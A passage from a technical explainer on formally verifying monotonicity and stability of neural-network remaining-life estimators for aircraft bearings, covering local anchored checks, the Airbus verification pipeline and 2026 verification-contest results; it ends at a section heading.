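Training can also directly penalize slopes with the wrong sign in the model's response to an indicator. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues apply such a penalty at points sampled evenly from the input range. If their verifier rejects the network, they train again with a stronger penalty until it passes. The guarantee comes from the verifier, because a low penalty at the sampled points does not rule out violations elsewhere. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports a run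 in which violations at the sampled points became small but persisted on a denser grid. The method it proposes fitted the data better than a network of Sartor and colleagues' type and left no violations on the grid in any of ten runs, although this does not prove that there are none between grid points.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues use a solver to find monotonicity violations that random samples would miss. The solver compares each training point with inputs that have higher values and inputs that have lower ones, and finds the worst violation in each direction. These counterexamples have no true labels, so for numerical predictions the researchers label the point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's current outputs for them. They then retrain the network and repeat the search. Starting from training points is faster than searching for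 any violating pair, and the researchers hoped it would also avoid unrealistic inputs.

Retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62 per cent on average. Prediction error also fell, from 9.33 to 8.63 for fuel economy and from 14.37 to as little as 11.66 on a house-price dataset. In most cases some violations remained, so the retrained network is still not guaranteed to be monotone.

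### Correcting the output of a trained model

All the methods so far require a new training run. For a network that is already trained, Sivaraman and colleagues propose a monotone envelope, which corrects each estimate as the network produces it. For a remaining-life estimator, the lower envelope searches all permitted windows with equal load and the same or less damage, and returns the lowest estimate among them. The upper envelope returns the highest estimate among windows with the same or more damage.

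The first toy network, at a load of 0.9, gives these results:

| Damage | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (hours) | 67 | 64 | 61 | 58 | 59 | 64 |
| Lower envelope | 67 | 64 | 61 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Upper envelope | 67 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The lower envelope is always monotone, because extra damage only adds windows to the search, and adding windows can't raise the lowest value. It is also the cautious choice for maintenance, since it never raises an estimate.

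The correction barely affected accuracy in Sivaraman and colleagues' tests. The fuel-economy error rose from 9.33 to 9.63, but fell to 8.81 when they first retrained the network on counterexamples. Each prediction took a few seconds longer. Finding the worst violating pair for a single input took 48 minutes, because both members of the pair could vary.

A delay of seconds would hardly matter for maintenance planning on the ground, but Sivaraman and colleagues found that the delay grows with the size of the network. For a Collins estimator, the solver would have to search over hundreds of readings for every estimate, and the guarantee fails if the solver stops before finding the true minimum. The search also covers unrealistic windows. If the network predicts 5 hours for an impossible window with little damage, the lower envelope predicts at most 5 hours for every window with more damage at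 the same load, including those from bearings with weeks left.

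## How do local checks on test points work?

When an engineer cannot retrain a finished estimator or prove it monotone over its whole input range, they can still check recorded windows one at a time to see whether raising the damage indicators could raise the estimate. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* describes how Collins researchers did this for their bearing-life network. They wrote stability and monotonicity as global properties, then reduced these to "a representative set of local properties" at the points of the test dataset.

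### From one global property to many local ones

Global monotonicity covers every ordered pair of permitted windows. In the local version, the starting window x must come from the test dataset, and the more damaged window x' may exceed x by at most a set amount. A dataset of 1,000 windows therefore gives the verifier 1,000 separate properties to check, each covering a small region.

Small regions are easier to verify, and starting from recorded windows keeps the check close to readings a bearing can produce. For example, if each reading can rise by at most 10 per cent, a smooth recording stays fairly smooth.

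The drawback is that the dataset determines where the checks take place. If all the test bearings ran at moderate load, no check starts from a window at high load, and the checks will miss a fault that appears only there, so it makes sense to examine the data before the network. Cofer's outline of the ForMuLA project includes both tasks, with statistical methods for data quality and formal methods for stability, robustness and monotonicity. The Collins researchers leave to future work the question of how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

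When a network has few inputs, engineers can check regions that together cover its whole input space. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a Collins method that divides the space into regions and checks that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where a check fails, the method samples or generates more data and divides the region more finely. This method differs from the bearing check mainly in the number of inputs, though it also verifies accuracy rather than monotonicity. A bearing window has too many readings to cover the whole input space this way, so the Collins researchers use the test dataset to choose which regions to check.

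### Setting up one check

The toy network from the earlier sections shows the procedure. It estimates remaining life as f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6) hours, where d is damage and u is load. Suppose the test point has damage 0.7 and load 0.95.

1. Run the network on the test point. The estimate is 100 − 42 + 4 = 62 hours.
2. Choose which inputs may rise, and by how much. Here damage may rise by up to 0.1, and load stays fixed.
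3. Write the region as linear constraints: 0.7 ≤ d ≤ 0.8 and u = 0.95.
4. Write down what would count as a violation: f(d,u) > 62.
5. Run the verifier, which looks for a point that meets all of these conditions at once.

At damage 0.8, the estimate is 100 − 48 + 12 = 64 hours, two hours more than at the test point, so the check fails. If the test point has damage 0.5 instead, the estimate falls steadily from 70 hours there to 64 as damage rises to 0.6, so the check passes.

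In the fourth step, engineers want to show that every window in the region obeys the limit, but the file they give the verifier describes a window that breaks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the contest's VNN-LIB format supported only searches for an input that satisfies given conditions, so whoever writes the property has to negate any "for all" statement by hand. If no input satisfies the negated statement, the property holds. It is easy to get the negation wrong. An engineer who wrote f(d,u) ≤ 62 in the fourth step would get the test point itself back as a "counterexample", whatever the network did elsewhere.

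#### Choosing the region for a real window

The engineer has more to decide when a window has 20 indicators and 40 time steps. Suppose the engineer wants to raise vibration energy by up to some amount and hold the other 760 readings fixed. One option is to let each of the 40 vibration readings rise independently within its own lower and upper limits. This corresponds to the strictest version of the requirement.

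Another option is to raise all 40 readings by the same amount s, so that x'ₜ = xₜ + s at every time step t. These constraints are also linear, but they link the readings to one another, and according to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints. An engineer can work around this by adding a layer in front of the network that takes s as its only input and produces the shifted window. The check then becomes much easier, because the estimate is a piecewise linear function of s, and a program can follow it from kink to kink to find its highest value.

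The engineer must also choose whether to raise indicators separately or together. Raising them together covers more, because the region includes every case where only one rises. It also catches faults that appear only when indicators rise together, as in the earlier example where the estimate fell when either of two indicators rose alone but rose when both did. However, the wider region is harder to verify.

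The number of checks can grow quickly. Raising 20 indicators one at a time in 100 test windows, by up to 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, takes 8,000 checks. Many are redundant because the region for a larger shift contains the regions for all smaller ones. A window that passes at one size therefore passes at every smaller size, and a window that fails at one size fails at every larger size. Engineers can start with a middle size, then try a larger one after a pass or a smaller one after a failure, until they find the largest shift that passes. This is more informative than a single pass or fail because it shows how far each indicator can rise before the estimate might exceed its starting value.

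Kirov and Rollini released the procedure that generates such properties for the Collins networks, along with the test data. The procedure picks test windows at random, using a seed that the user can change.

### Why an anchored check needs only one run

The check on the toy network is anchored, since it compares every estimate in the region with the estimate at the test point. The public Collins properties must be anchored too, because Ladner and colleagues describe them as shifts "from a given point", and the file format of the time could refer to only one run of one network. A property in that format can compare the estimate with a fixed number, but not with a second estimate that also varies. The study's own properties are probably anchored as well, because it also states them at test points and encodes them as linear constraints.

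In an anchored check, the engineer has already run the network on x, so f(x) is a known number, such as 62. Only x' is unknown, so the verifier doesn't need a second copy of the network or a way to track how two runs are related.

#### No room for error at the test point

Anchoring makes the computation smaller, but it requires the verifier's upper bound to be exact. The region contains the test point x, so the highest estimate in the region is at least f(x), and the verifier has to prove that it is exactly f(x). A bound that is too high by a tenth of an hour fails, even if the estimate drops steeply everywhere else in the region.

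Rounding can produce a misleading counterexample for the same reason. If the network outputs 62.00004 hours for the test point and the property file records the limit as 62.0000, the output already exceeds the limit. A verifier can then correctly return the test point as a counterexample to the property as written, even though no indicator has risen.

The organisers of the 2026 verification contest changed their rules to handle small numerical differences of this kind. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. According to Ladner and colleagues, a submitted input must now meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only after allowing a difference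 of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't overrule another tool's proof.

A difference of 0.0001 in the output is about a third of a second if the network estimates remaining life in hours, but half an hour if it outputs remaining life as a fraction of 5,000 hours. Engineers therefore need to know the units of the raw output to set a tolerance for a monotonicity check. A simple solution is to count a rise as a violation only if it is at least, say, one minute. They could also require a minimum shift, which excludes the test point and its immediate surroundings from the region. This gives the verifier some margin but leaves very small shifts unchecked.

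### Bounds first, then simulation

The Collins researchers verify their local properties in two steps, which they say improves completeness and scalability. The first step is abstract interpretation, which analyses a whole region at once. Bound propagation, described earlier, is a common form of it. If the resulting upper bound on the estimate does not exceed the limit, the property holds throughout the region.

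If the bound exceeds the limit, the researchers use simulation-based falsification, running the network on individual inputs to search for a counterexample. The check fails if they find one and remains undecided otherwise.

Three checks on the toy network show the possible outcomes. Each uses a load of 0.95 and lets damage rise by up to 0.1. The upper bound comes from the simplest calculation, which maximizes 100 − 60d and the ReLU term separately and adds the results.

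| Damage at test point | Estimate there (hours) | Upper bound on the region | True highest estimate | Result after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Proved |
| 0.6 | 64 | 68 | 64 | No verdict |
| 0.7 | 62 | 70 | 64 | Counterexample |

For the test point at damage 0.5, the ReLU unit stays off over the whole region, so the bound is exact and immediately proves the property. For the one at 0.7, the bound of 70 is inconclusive, but any simulated input with more damage has an estimate above the test point's 62, which refutes the property.

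The property holds in the middle case, but neither step can prove it. The unit switches on at damage 0.65, so the calculation adds the highest value of 100 − 60d, which is 64 at damage 0.6, to the highest value of the ReLU term, which is 4 at damage 0.7, even though no input has both values. Simulation finds no counterexample because none exists. The estimate falls from 64 to 61 hours and then climbs to 62. That rise would fail a pairwise check, but the estimate stays below the anchor's.

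#### Settling the open cases

A better bound can settle the middle case. In this region the input to the ReLU unit runs from −0.05 to 0.05, and its output from 0 to 0.05. The output never lies above the straight line between these endpoints, which is 0.5·(d − 0.6). Substituting this line for the unit gives

f(d, 0.95) ≤ 100 − 60d + 40·(d − 0.6) = 76 − 20d.

The right-hand side is highest at damage 0.6, where it equals 64, so the check passes. Keeping d in the formula improves the result because the fall in one term offsets the rise in the other.

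CROWN, a widely used method, bounds networks with straight lines in this way. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a talk on work at Airbus, compares two ways of carrying such lines through a network. Going forward from the input takes about as much computation as running the network. Going backward from the output gives more accurate bounds and takes, at best, about as much computation as a gradient, but it requires preliminary bounds on the units.

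Even good linear bounds lose accuracy over many layers, so another remedy is to cut the region into pieces. If the damage range from 0.6 to 0.7 is divided into four equal intervals, the simple calculation gives upper bounds of 64, 62.5, 63 and 63.5 hours, all within the limit. This works well for a single input, but when many readings can rise independently, verifiers have to split on ReLU units or pass the problem to an exact solver.

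When the estimator is not monotone near a test point, a stronger search than random sampling is more likely to find the violation. At a test point with damage 0.62 and load 0.95, the estimate is 62.8 hours. If damage can rise by up to 0.15, the estimate exceeds 62.8 hours only when damage is above 0.74, which is the last fifth of the interval. Ten random inputs would all miss that region about one time in nine. If a violation required ten readings to be in the top fifth of their permitted rise at once, a random input would have about a one in ten million chance of finding it. Testing the window with every reading raised as far as permitted takes little compute and would catch many such violations, and a search that follows the network's gradient can look for others.

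Engineers should count undecided checks separately. If they report only that 95 of 100 checks found no violation, a reader can't tell whether the verifier proved all 95 or proved 50 and left 45 undecided. The share of undecided checks depends on the tools as well as the network. EASA's summary of ForMuLA says that formal tools need to scale further before they suit machine-learning applications, especially models with many inputs.

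### The Airbus pipeline adds an exact step

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, measured how much time a combination of methods can save. Their networks predict the stress in parts of an aircraft's structure from the loads on it, replacing slow engineering simulations. Airbus wants such predictions to plan maintenance for each aircraft individually, instead of assuming that the whole fleet has had equally heavy use. The networks were research prototypes with 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each, and 81 outputs.

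The property was local stability, which limits how much each output may change when every load can vary by up to 5 per cent of its value at the test point. Outputs of up to 10 in size could change by at most 1, and larger outputs by at most 5 per cent. A test point failed if any of its 81 outputs broke its limit. The limit drops abruptly just above 10, so an output of 11 could change by only 0.55. Most of the violations involved outputs above 10.

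Shifting each reading in proportion to its value leaves a reading of zero unchanged, which also matters for bearings. If developers have rescaled the readings so that zero is the average, the check barely changes readings near the average and changes extreme ones the most. Making the shift proportional to the reading's permitted range avoids this.

Airbus had previously assessed stability by trying random inputs around each test point, which was slow and incomplete with so many loads to vary. The new pipeline has three stages:

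1. Projected gradient descent tries to push each output beyond its limits, upward and downward, in 20 small steps. A success refutes stability for that test point.
2. CROWN computes bounds for the remaining points and proves stability where the bounds stay within the limits.
3. A mixed-integer solver settles whatever is left. The program encodes every unit of the network and requires at least one output to break a limit. If it has a solution, the point is unstable, and if it has none, the point is stable.

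The solver could take up to 300 seconds per point before giving up, but never needed that long. The researchers ran the pipeline on 1,000 test points whose distribution matched the training data. They report full results for two of their five networks, which differ in how many epochs, or passes through the training data, they were trained for:

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points refuted by the gradient search | 442 | 448 |
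| Points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points left for the solver, all proved stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages (seconds) | 17 | 320 |
| Time for the exact stage alone on all points (seconds) | 267 | 1,091 |

The full pipeline was about 16 times as fast as the exact stage alone on the first network and about 3 times as fast on the second. On the second network, the solver spent 307 of the 320 seconds on 23 points.

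#### What each stage contributes

The gradient search saves time because bounds can't show that a point is unstable. Without the search, CROWN passes every unstable point to the solver, along with the few stable points it can't prove. On the 2-epoch network, CROWN and the exact stage together took 267 seconds, no less than the exact stage alone. Leaving out CROWN raised the time from 320 to 580 seconds on the 500-epoch network, but only from 17 to 20 seconds on the 2-epoch network. The exact stage computes simpler bounds of its own before it calls the solver, and these were nearly always enough for the 2-epoch network.

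With the same bounds and the same gradient search, the Collins method would have left 4 of 1,000 points undecided on one network and 23 on the other. It computes the bounds before searching, but the order affects only the running time. The solver eventually settled these points and found them all stable. On these networks, then, the gradient search happened to find a counterexample at every unstable point.

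That is encouraging for simulation-based search, but these networks may have been easy to refute. Nearly half of the test points were unstable, and one faulty output out of 81 was enough to make a point unstable. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that as they make the networks more stable, counterexamples will become harder to find and the formal stages will take longer. They note that more advanced searches may then be necessary.

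Longer training did not make the networks more stable. After 2 epochs, 44.2 per cent of points had a violation, and after 500 epochs, 44.8 per cent did. The team therefore began to train the networks for stability. One method, described in Ducoffe's talk, adds perturbed inputs to the training data. Another, certified training, computes bounds on the outputs around each training point and penalises the network when these bounds exceed the permitted limits. The team trained separate single-output networks in this way for five problematic outputs, and successful attacks fell by 5 to 10 per cent compared with the earlier networks.

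#### Using the pipeline for monotonicity

Airbus released the pipeline as open-source software that lets users define their own properties, and Ducoffe lists partial monotonicity among the requirements for models of this kind. The pipeline would need few changes to run an anchored monotonicity check. The damage indicators would only increase, the other inputs would stay fixed, and the single output would have an upper limit of f(x) and no lower limit.

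The checks would probably take longer for a bearing estimator. A stability requirement lets the prediction change somewhat, so a slightly loose bound can still prove it. The monotonicity check allows no such slack unless engineers add a tolerance. The Airbus networks also have only 330 ReLU units, while the first layer alone of a convolutional estimator may have more than 1,000. CROWN would therefore leave more points for the solver, which could reach the time limit on some of them without a verdict.

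## What have local checks found on real prognostic networks?

In the 2026 verification contest, seven tools settled all 62 properties in the public Collins benchmark of bearing-life networks, and none took more than about 13 seconds on any property. They did so even though the Collins networks look harder to verify than the Airbus ones. Müller and colleagues count between 5,500 and 28,000 units in the Collins networks, compared with 330 in an Airbus network.

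### What the 62 properties ask

All three Collins networks learned from the same records of mechanical parts degrading during flight. They differ in number of filters and input window size. The script Kirov and Rollini released generates local properties around randomly picked test windows. These properties cover robustness to shifts of 5 to 40 per cent in 2 to 16 readings, and monotonicity under shifts of 5 to 20 per cent.

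The benchmark also has "if-then" properties, which do not start from a test window. For example, an engineer could require that the network never predict more than 50 hours of remaining life for a window with strong vibration throughout.

Ladner and colleagues report that the 62 problems use only 41 property files, so some files must be used with more than one network. The 62 verdicts therefore cover fewer than 62 separate situations.

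The difficulty depends more on how many readings may vary at once than on the length of the window. Müller and colleagues list an "effective" input size of 2 to 200 for this benchmark, which appears to count the readings that a property leaves free. The 2026 report lists 400 to 800, the size of the whole window. The contest still labels the benchmark with the year 2022, so the earlier figure may still apply. If it does, no property varied more than 200 readings at once, which is at most half a window.

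### From five entrants to a solved benchmark

In 2022, five of the eleven competing tools entered the Collins benchmark. One of the five, CGDTest, was a testing program that could find counterexamples but could not prove anything. The verifier nnenum, from Stony Brook University, did not enter that year. It had joined by 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, listed it among the entrants along with α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA. In 2026 it was one of seven tools with a perfect score:

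| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, n2v, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Vibecheck took about a minute to solve all 62 problems, excluding startup time. The time limits allowed nearly six minutes per problem on average. Times this short suggest that bounds alone settled most of the problems. Over such a narrow region, most of the thousands of units probably stay either on or off, which leaves few to split on.

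CORA, which computes bounds, proved every property that was true but found no counterexamples. SobolBox, which tries inputs without using the weights, found all 17 counterexamples in under six seconds each. Together they would have settled the whole benchmark. The two-step method of Kirov and colleagues similarly combines bounds with simulation. SobolBox's success shows that these violations were easy to find.

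One problem took CORA 20 seconds, though it proved nearly all the others in 0.4 seconds. SobolBox searched for more than 16 minutes on the same problem before reporting that the property held, while α,β-CROWN took one second, as it did for the rest. A property that is slow to verify with one tool may therefore be quick to verify with another, so an engineer with an undecided check should try a second verifier before changing the network.

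### Why 17 out of 62 is not a monotonicity failure rate

The contest's results table identifies each Collins problem only by a number, so it doesn't show whether a given refutation concerns robustness, monotonicity or an if-then range. All 17 refutations could come from robustness properties, some of which shift readings by as much as 40 per cent, or a large share could come from monotonicity. The totals show only that the seven tools decided every problem in the set, including those on monotonicity.

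Someone could sort the property files by type and match them to the numbers, but a simple count of refutations could still mislead. A window that fails at 5 per cent also fails at 10, 15 and 20 per cent if the same readings vary, so one faulty window could account for four refutations. A useful failure rate would give the share of windows that fail at each shift size.

Kirov and Rollini offer the benchmark's properties for assessing how well verification tools apply and scale. A set with no false properties would test only whether a tool can prove things, so the refutations are weak evidence of whether Collins would accept such a network for service.

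### Following the estimate through time is a different check

Four of the seven successful tools, NNV, n2v, nnenum and Vibecheck, use star sets. A star set describes a region by a centre point, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far one may move along them. The tools can compute the effect of a layer of weighted sums exactly by transforming the centre and the directions. When a ReLU unit may be on for some points in the set and off for others, an exact analysis splits the set in two and follows both parts. A faster, over-approximate analysis encloses both parts in one larger set, which may include outputs the network never produces.

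NNV first tests a fixed number of simulated inputs. If none of them breaks the property, it runs a coarse over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact analysis where feasible. When a property fails, the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that break it, where most tools would return a single example. For a bearing window, an engineer could see which combinations of raised readings push the estimate up.

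Because star sets give a range of possible estimates, an engineer could also use them to check whether the estimates fall over time. The engineer would take successive windows from one engine's recorded run, allow a little noise in the readings, compute the range of estimates for each window, and check that the ranges move down. This is easy to mistake for a test of monotonicity.

However, every indicator may change from one window to the next. Suppose an estimator computes 100 + 10v − 30T hours, where v is vibration and T is temperature, and both count as damage indicators. If both rise by 0.1 between two windows, the estimate falls by 2 hours, as it should. But if vibration alone rises by 0.1, the estimate increases by 1 hour. An anchored check, which holds temperature fixed, would catch this fault, but the check over time would miss it on any run where temperature rises at least a third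 as fast as vibration.

Ranges that fall from one window to the next don't prove that the estimate falls. If the range is 58 to 62 hours for one window and 57 to 61 for the next, the estimate could still rise from 58 to 61. A rise is ruled out only if the top of the later range is no higher than the bottom of the earlier one. If the ranges are four hours wide and drop by an hour per step, this is true only for windows at least four steps apart.

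### How often were the verifiers wrong?

In the regular part of the 2026 contest, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one answer. Agate had 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, Act 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The count includes refutations without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for submission. On the Collins benchmark, Agate's 17 penalties were for the same 17 properties that other tools refuted, so its verdicts there may well have been right.

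NeuralSAT and nnenum made no errors on the Collins networks. Nearly all of their penalties came from safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. A tool can therefore give wrong answers even on small networks, and one that makes no errors on one benchmark may still make them on another.

The contest can also miss false proofs. Organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, Act reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Act may have had a better method for these networks. But the designers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, so Act's other 77 answers would have been hard to contradict even if some were wrong. The designers themselves warn that the benchmark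 may not expose unsound tools.

SobolBox, whose "proved" verdicts rest on sampling, is a clearer example. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine "proved" properties, more than any other tool, along with two penalties. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing gains points on average if more than 94 per cent of the guesses are right. This scoring is reasonable for a contest, but an engineer who needs a proof can't rely on a tool's score alone.

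The organisers have reduced the incentive to rush. In 2022, tools lost 100 points for a wrong answer, and the fastest correct tool received a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues report a higher penalty and no speed bonus.

#### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

SoundnessBench, with its deliberately hidden counterexamples, can expose false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed. A tool that treats a failed search as a proof will give a wrong answer. The seven tools with results on its 60 problems did as follows:

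| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalised | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

CORA and SuperSimple found none of the hidden counterexamples, but they avoided any penalty by leaving those problems undecided, as a sound verifier should when its search fails. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, was the only tool to answer all 60 problems, and it got one wrong.

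Developers of prognostic networks could run the same kind of test on their verifiers. They could build a small network with a known rise in a narrow corner, like the toy estimator in the earlier sections, and check whether the verifier ever reports a proof of monotonicity for a region that includes the rise.

As a different safeguard, Act runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it has computed. An output outside those bounds reveals a bug in the verifier without a second tool. Samples can miss an error, though, and Act still received ten penalties.

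#### How much agreement adds

The 45 proved Collins properties are unusually well supported. Eight tools from six research groups, including CORA, proved each of them, and no tool found a counterexample, so a bug in one program could not produce this result. The eight results are not fully independent, because the tools share some ideas and two of the groups supplied two tools each.

Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular part of the contest, came second overall and received no penalties. This record is good evidence of its reliability on such problems, but it doesn't replace checking the individual proofs.

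Agreement among the verifiers doesn't protect against a mistake in the property file, because they all use the same one. If the file raises the wrong reading or reverses an inequality, all eight can correctly prove a property the engineer didn't intend.

Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to submit a proof with each "proved" verdict. A separate, much simpler program could then check every step, so engineers would have to trust only that checker and the property file, not the verifier.

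### Rounding errors and stricter counterexamples

In 2026 the organisers decided to hold counterexamples to the exact input conditions. This matters especially for anchored monotonicity checks, because a tolerance on the inputs could make a correctly falling estimate look like a violation. For example, the toy network f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6) gives an estimate of 70 hours at a test point with damage 0.5 and load 0.95. The check covers damage from 0.5 upwards, and the estimate must not exceed 70. If the rules accept inputs that miss the region by 0.0001, a tool can submit damage 0.4999, for which the estimate is 70.006 hours. This exceeds the limit only because the bearing has less damage, which should raise the estimate.

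Exact input conditions remove this problem, but not rounding in the network's own arithmetic. Many verifiers model the network using exact real arithmetic. The software that runs the network usually stores about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Near 62 hours, neighbouring values in this format are about four millionths of an hour apart, and errors can build up over many operations.

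A maintenance planner would never notice such differences, but they can determine the result of an anchored check because it has no margin at the test point. Ladner and colleagues accept that their fixed software environment makes borderline results reproducible but does not make them valid for every implementation. A network in service may run on different hardware and give very slightly different estimates.

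The contest's tools handle rounding in different ways. PyRAT's developers say that its results on an ordinary processor account for rounding. α,β-CROWN can use either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and 64-bit numbers make the errors much smaller but don't eliminate them. A tolerance of one minute in the property should leave plenty of room for accumulated errors, because it is more than four thousand times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit values near 62 hours.

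### What is now routine, and what remains untested

Several freely available verifiers now routinely check local properties on networks like the Collins ones. The 8,000 checks in the previous section's example would take a little over two hours on one machine, at about a second each, so computing time is no longer a good reason to check only a handful of test windows.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier. Its developer argues that a benchmark is of limited use for measuring progress once simple methods solve almost all of it. SuperSimple has no results on the Collins networks, but seven perfect scores suggest that the Collins benchmark is close to that point. A harder version could raise more readings at once or allow shifts well above 20 per cent, to show where the tools begin to fail.

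It could also include pairwise checks. The Collins monotonicity properties start from a fixed window, so we can't tell from their quick proofs how long it would take to compare every ordered pair within a region. The contest's monotonic_acasxu benchmark can't provide that estimate either, because all its properties were false and its networks come from a five-input family.

Other estimators of similar size may be harder to check than the Collins networks. The contest's CORA benchmark uses image classifiers with 1,750 ReLU units, far fewer than the smallest Collins network, yet the best tools settled only 152 of its 180 problems within limits of about 30 seconds each. The size of the permitted input changes and how a network was trained can matter more than the number of units. All three Collins networks share a training dataset and general design, so another company's estimator, or the same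 one after retraining, needs its own trial run to show whether its checks are quick.

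## How much do local checks say about the whole input range?

A globally monotone estimator passes every local check, so a single genuine failure proves that an estimator is not globally monotone. Passing proves much less, because a fault may lie in a part of the range that no test window comes near. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* replaces global properties with local ones at the test points. In a note, the Collins researchers left a closer study of this step to future work, including empirical evidence that it is feasible and mathematical bounds on the error it introduces. They don't seem to have published either since.

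Robustness verification for classifiers has the same gap. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that local robustness results don't carry over to unseen inputs, and they propose a global property instead.

Empirical evidence would be fairly easy to gather, though bounds on the error are harder to obtain. Researchers could train a few hundred small estimators, with few enough inputs for a global proof, and count how many pass every local check but fail the global one. For full-size networks, they could search the whole range for counterexamples that the local checks missed. Kirov and Rollini have published the networks, test data and property generator needed for this search.

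### Joining checked regions together

Pairwise local checks can be combined into a larger proof. Suppose window x' has more damage than window x, and we move from x to x' along a path on which no damage indicator falls and all other inputs stay fixed. If pairwise-checked regions cover the path and each overlaps the next, we can pick a point on the path in every overlap. Each step from x through these points to x' stays inside a single checked region, so the estimate can't rise on any step and therefore can't be higher at x' than at x.

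*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that could check such regions by comparing the signs of the slopes on every linear piece inside them. If the signs disagree, the method shows which part of the region causes the disagreement.

Anchored checks can't be combined this way to prove monotonicity over a range, even when their regions cover it without gaps. For the toy network from the earlier sections, f(d,u) = 100 − 60d + 80·max(0, d+u−1.6), an engineer runs anchored checks at a load of 0.9 from damage 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each allowing damage to rise by up to 0.2. The estimates at these test points are 100, 88, 76 and 64 hours, and all four checks pass. Together they cover every damage value from 0 to 0.8, yet the estimate rises from 58 hours at damage 0.7 to 60 at damage 0.8.

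The four passed checks prove that the estimate at 0.8 is no higher than at any test point, because each check ends where the next begins. But they don't compare 0.7 with 0.8, since neither is a test point. Anchored checks can be chained only through windows that the engineer has tested.

Chains may also need to be long. Some of the laboratory bearings mentioned earlier ran until their vibration peaks passed 20 g. If a healthy bearing peaks at 0.5 g and each check allows a rise of 20 per cent of the current reading, it takes 21 checks in a row to get from 0.5 g to 20 g. A recorded run doesn't usually contain the windows needed for such a chain, because some readings fall by chance from one window to the next.

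#### How little of the range the regions fill

Covering the whole input range requires far more regions than anyone could check. Suppose each of 400 readings has a permitted range of length 1, and each checked region is a box 0.2 wide on every axis. One box fills 0.2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸⁰, of the whole input range. A billion boxes fill at most about 10⁻²⁷¹ of it.

Even wide boxes cover little of the input range. A box that spans 90 per cent of every axis fills less than a billionth of a billionth of it, and one that spans 99 per cent fills only 1.8 per cent. Many real checks also hold some readings fixed, so the region they cover has no volume.

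These figures overstate the practical problem because nearly all of the range consists of windows that no bearing would produce. Cofer's list of possible tools for aviation includes tests based on the lower-dimensional surface where real inputs concentrate. If realistic windows differed in only five independent ways, 5⁵ = 3,125 regions would cover them, each spanning a fifth of the range in every direction. But engineers would first need a reliable description of that surface.

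### What a long run of passes shows

Test windows can also serve as a random sample. Suppose a share p of all the windows that the estimator will meet in service would fail the local check. If an engineer draws n of them independently, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this is very unlikely, so a run of passes is evidence that p is small. Setting the chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence:

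p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent windows, all passing | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The confidence level means that an engineer who uses this procedure on many estimators will state a bound that is too low at most one time in 20.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for 400 readings as for two. But it applies only to windows like those in the sample, and it limits only how often one particular check would fail in service. An estimator can meet a bound of 0.3 per cent and still break the requirement almost everywhere else in the permitted range.

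Engineers have to count undecided checks as failures, since any of them might hide a violation. If 997 of 1,000 windows pass and three are undecided, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if all 1,000 had passed. If developers retrain a network until it passes on one set of windows, they need a fresh set to estimate how often it fails elsewhere.

#### Windows from one bearing are not independent

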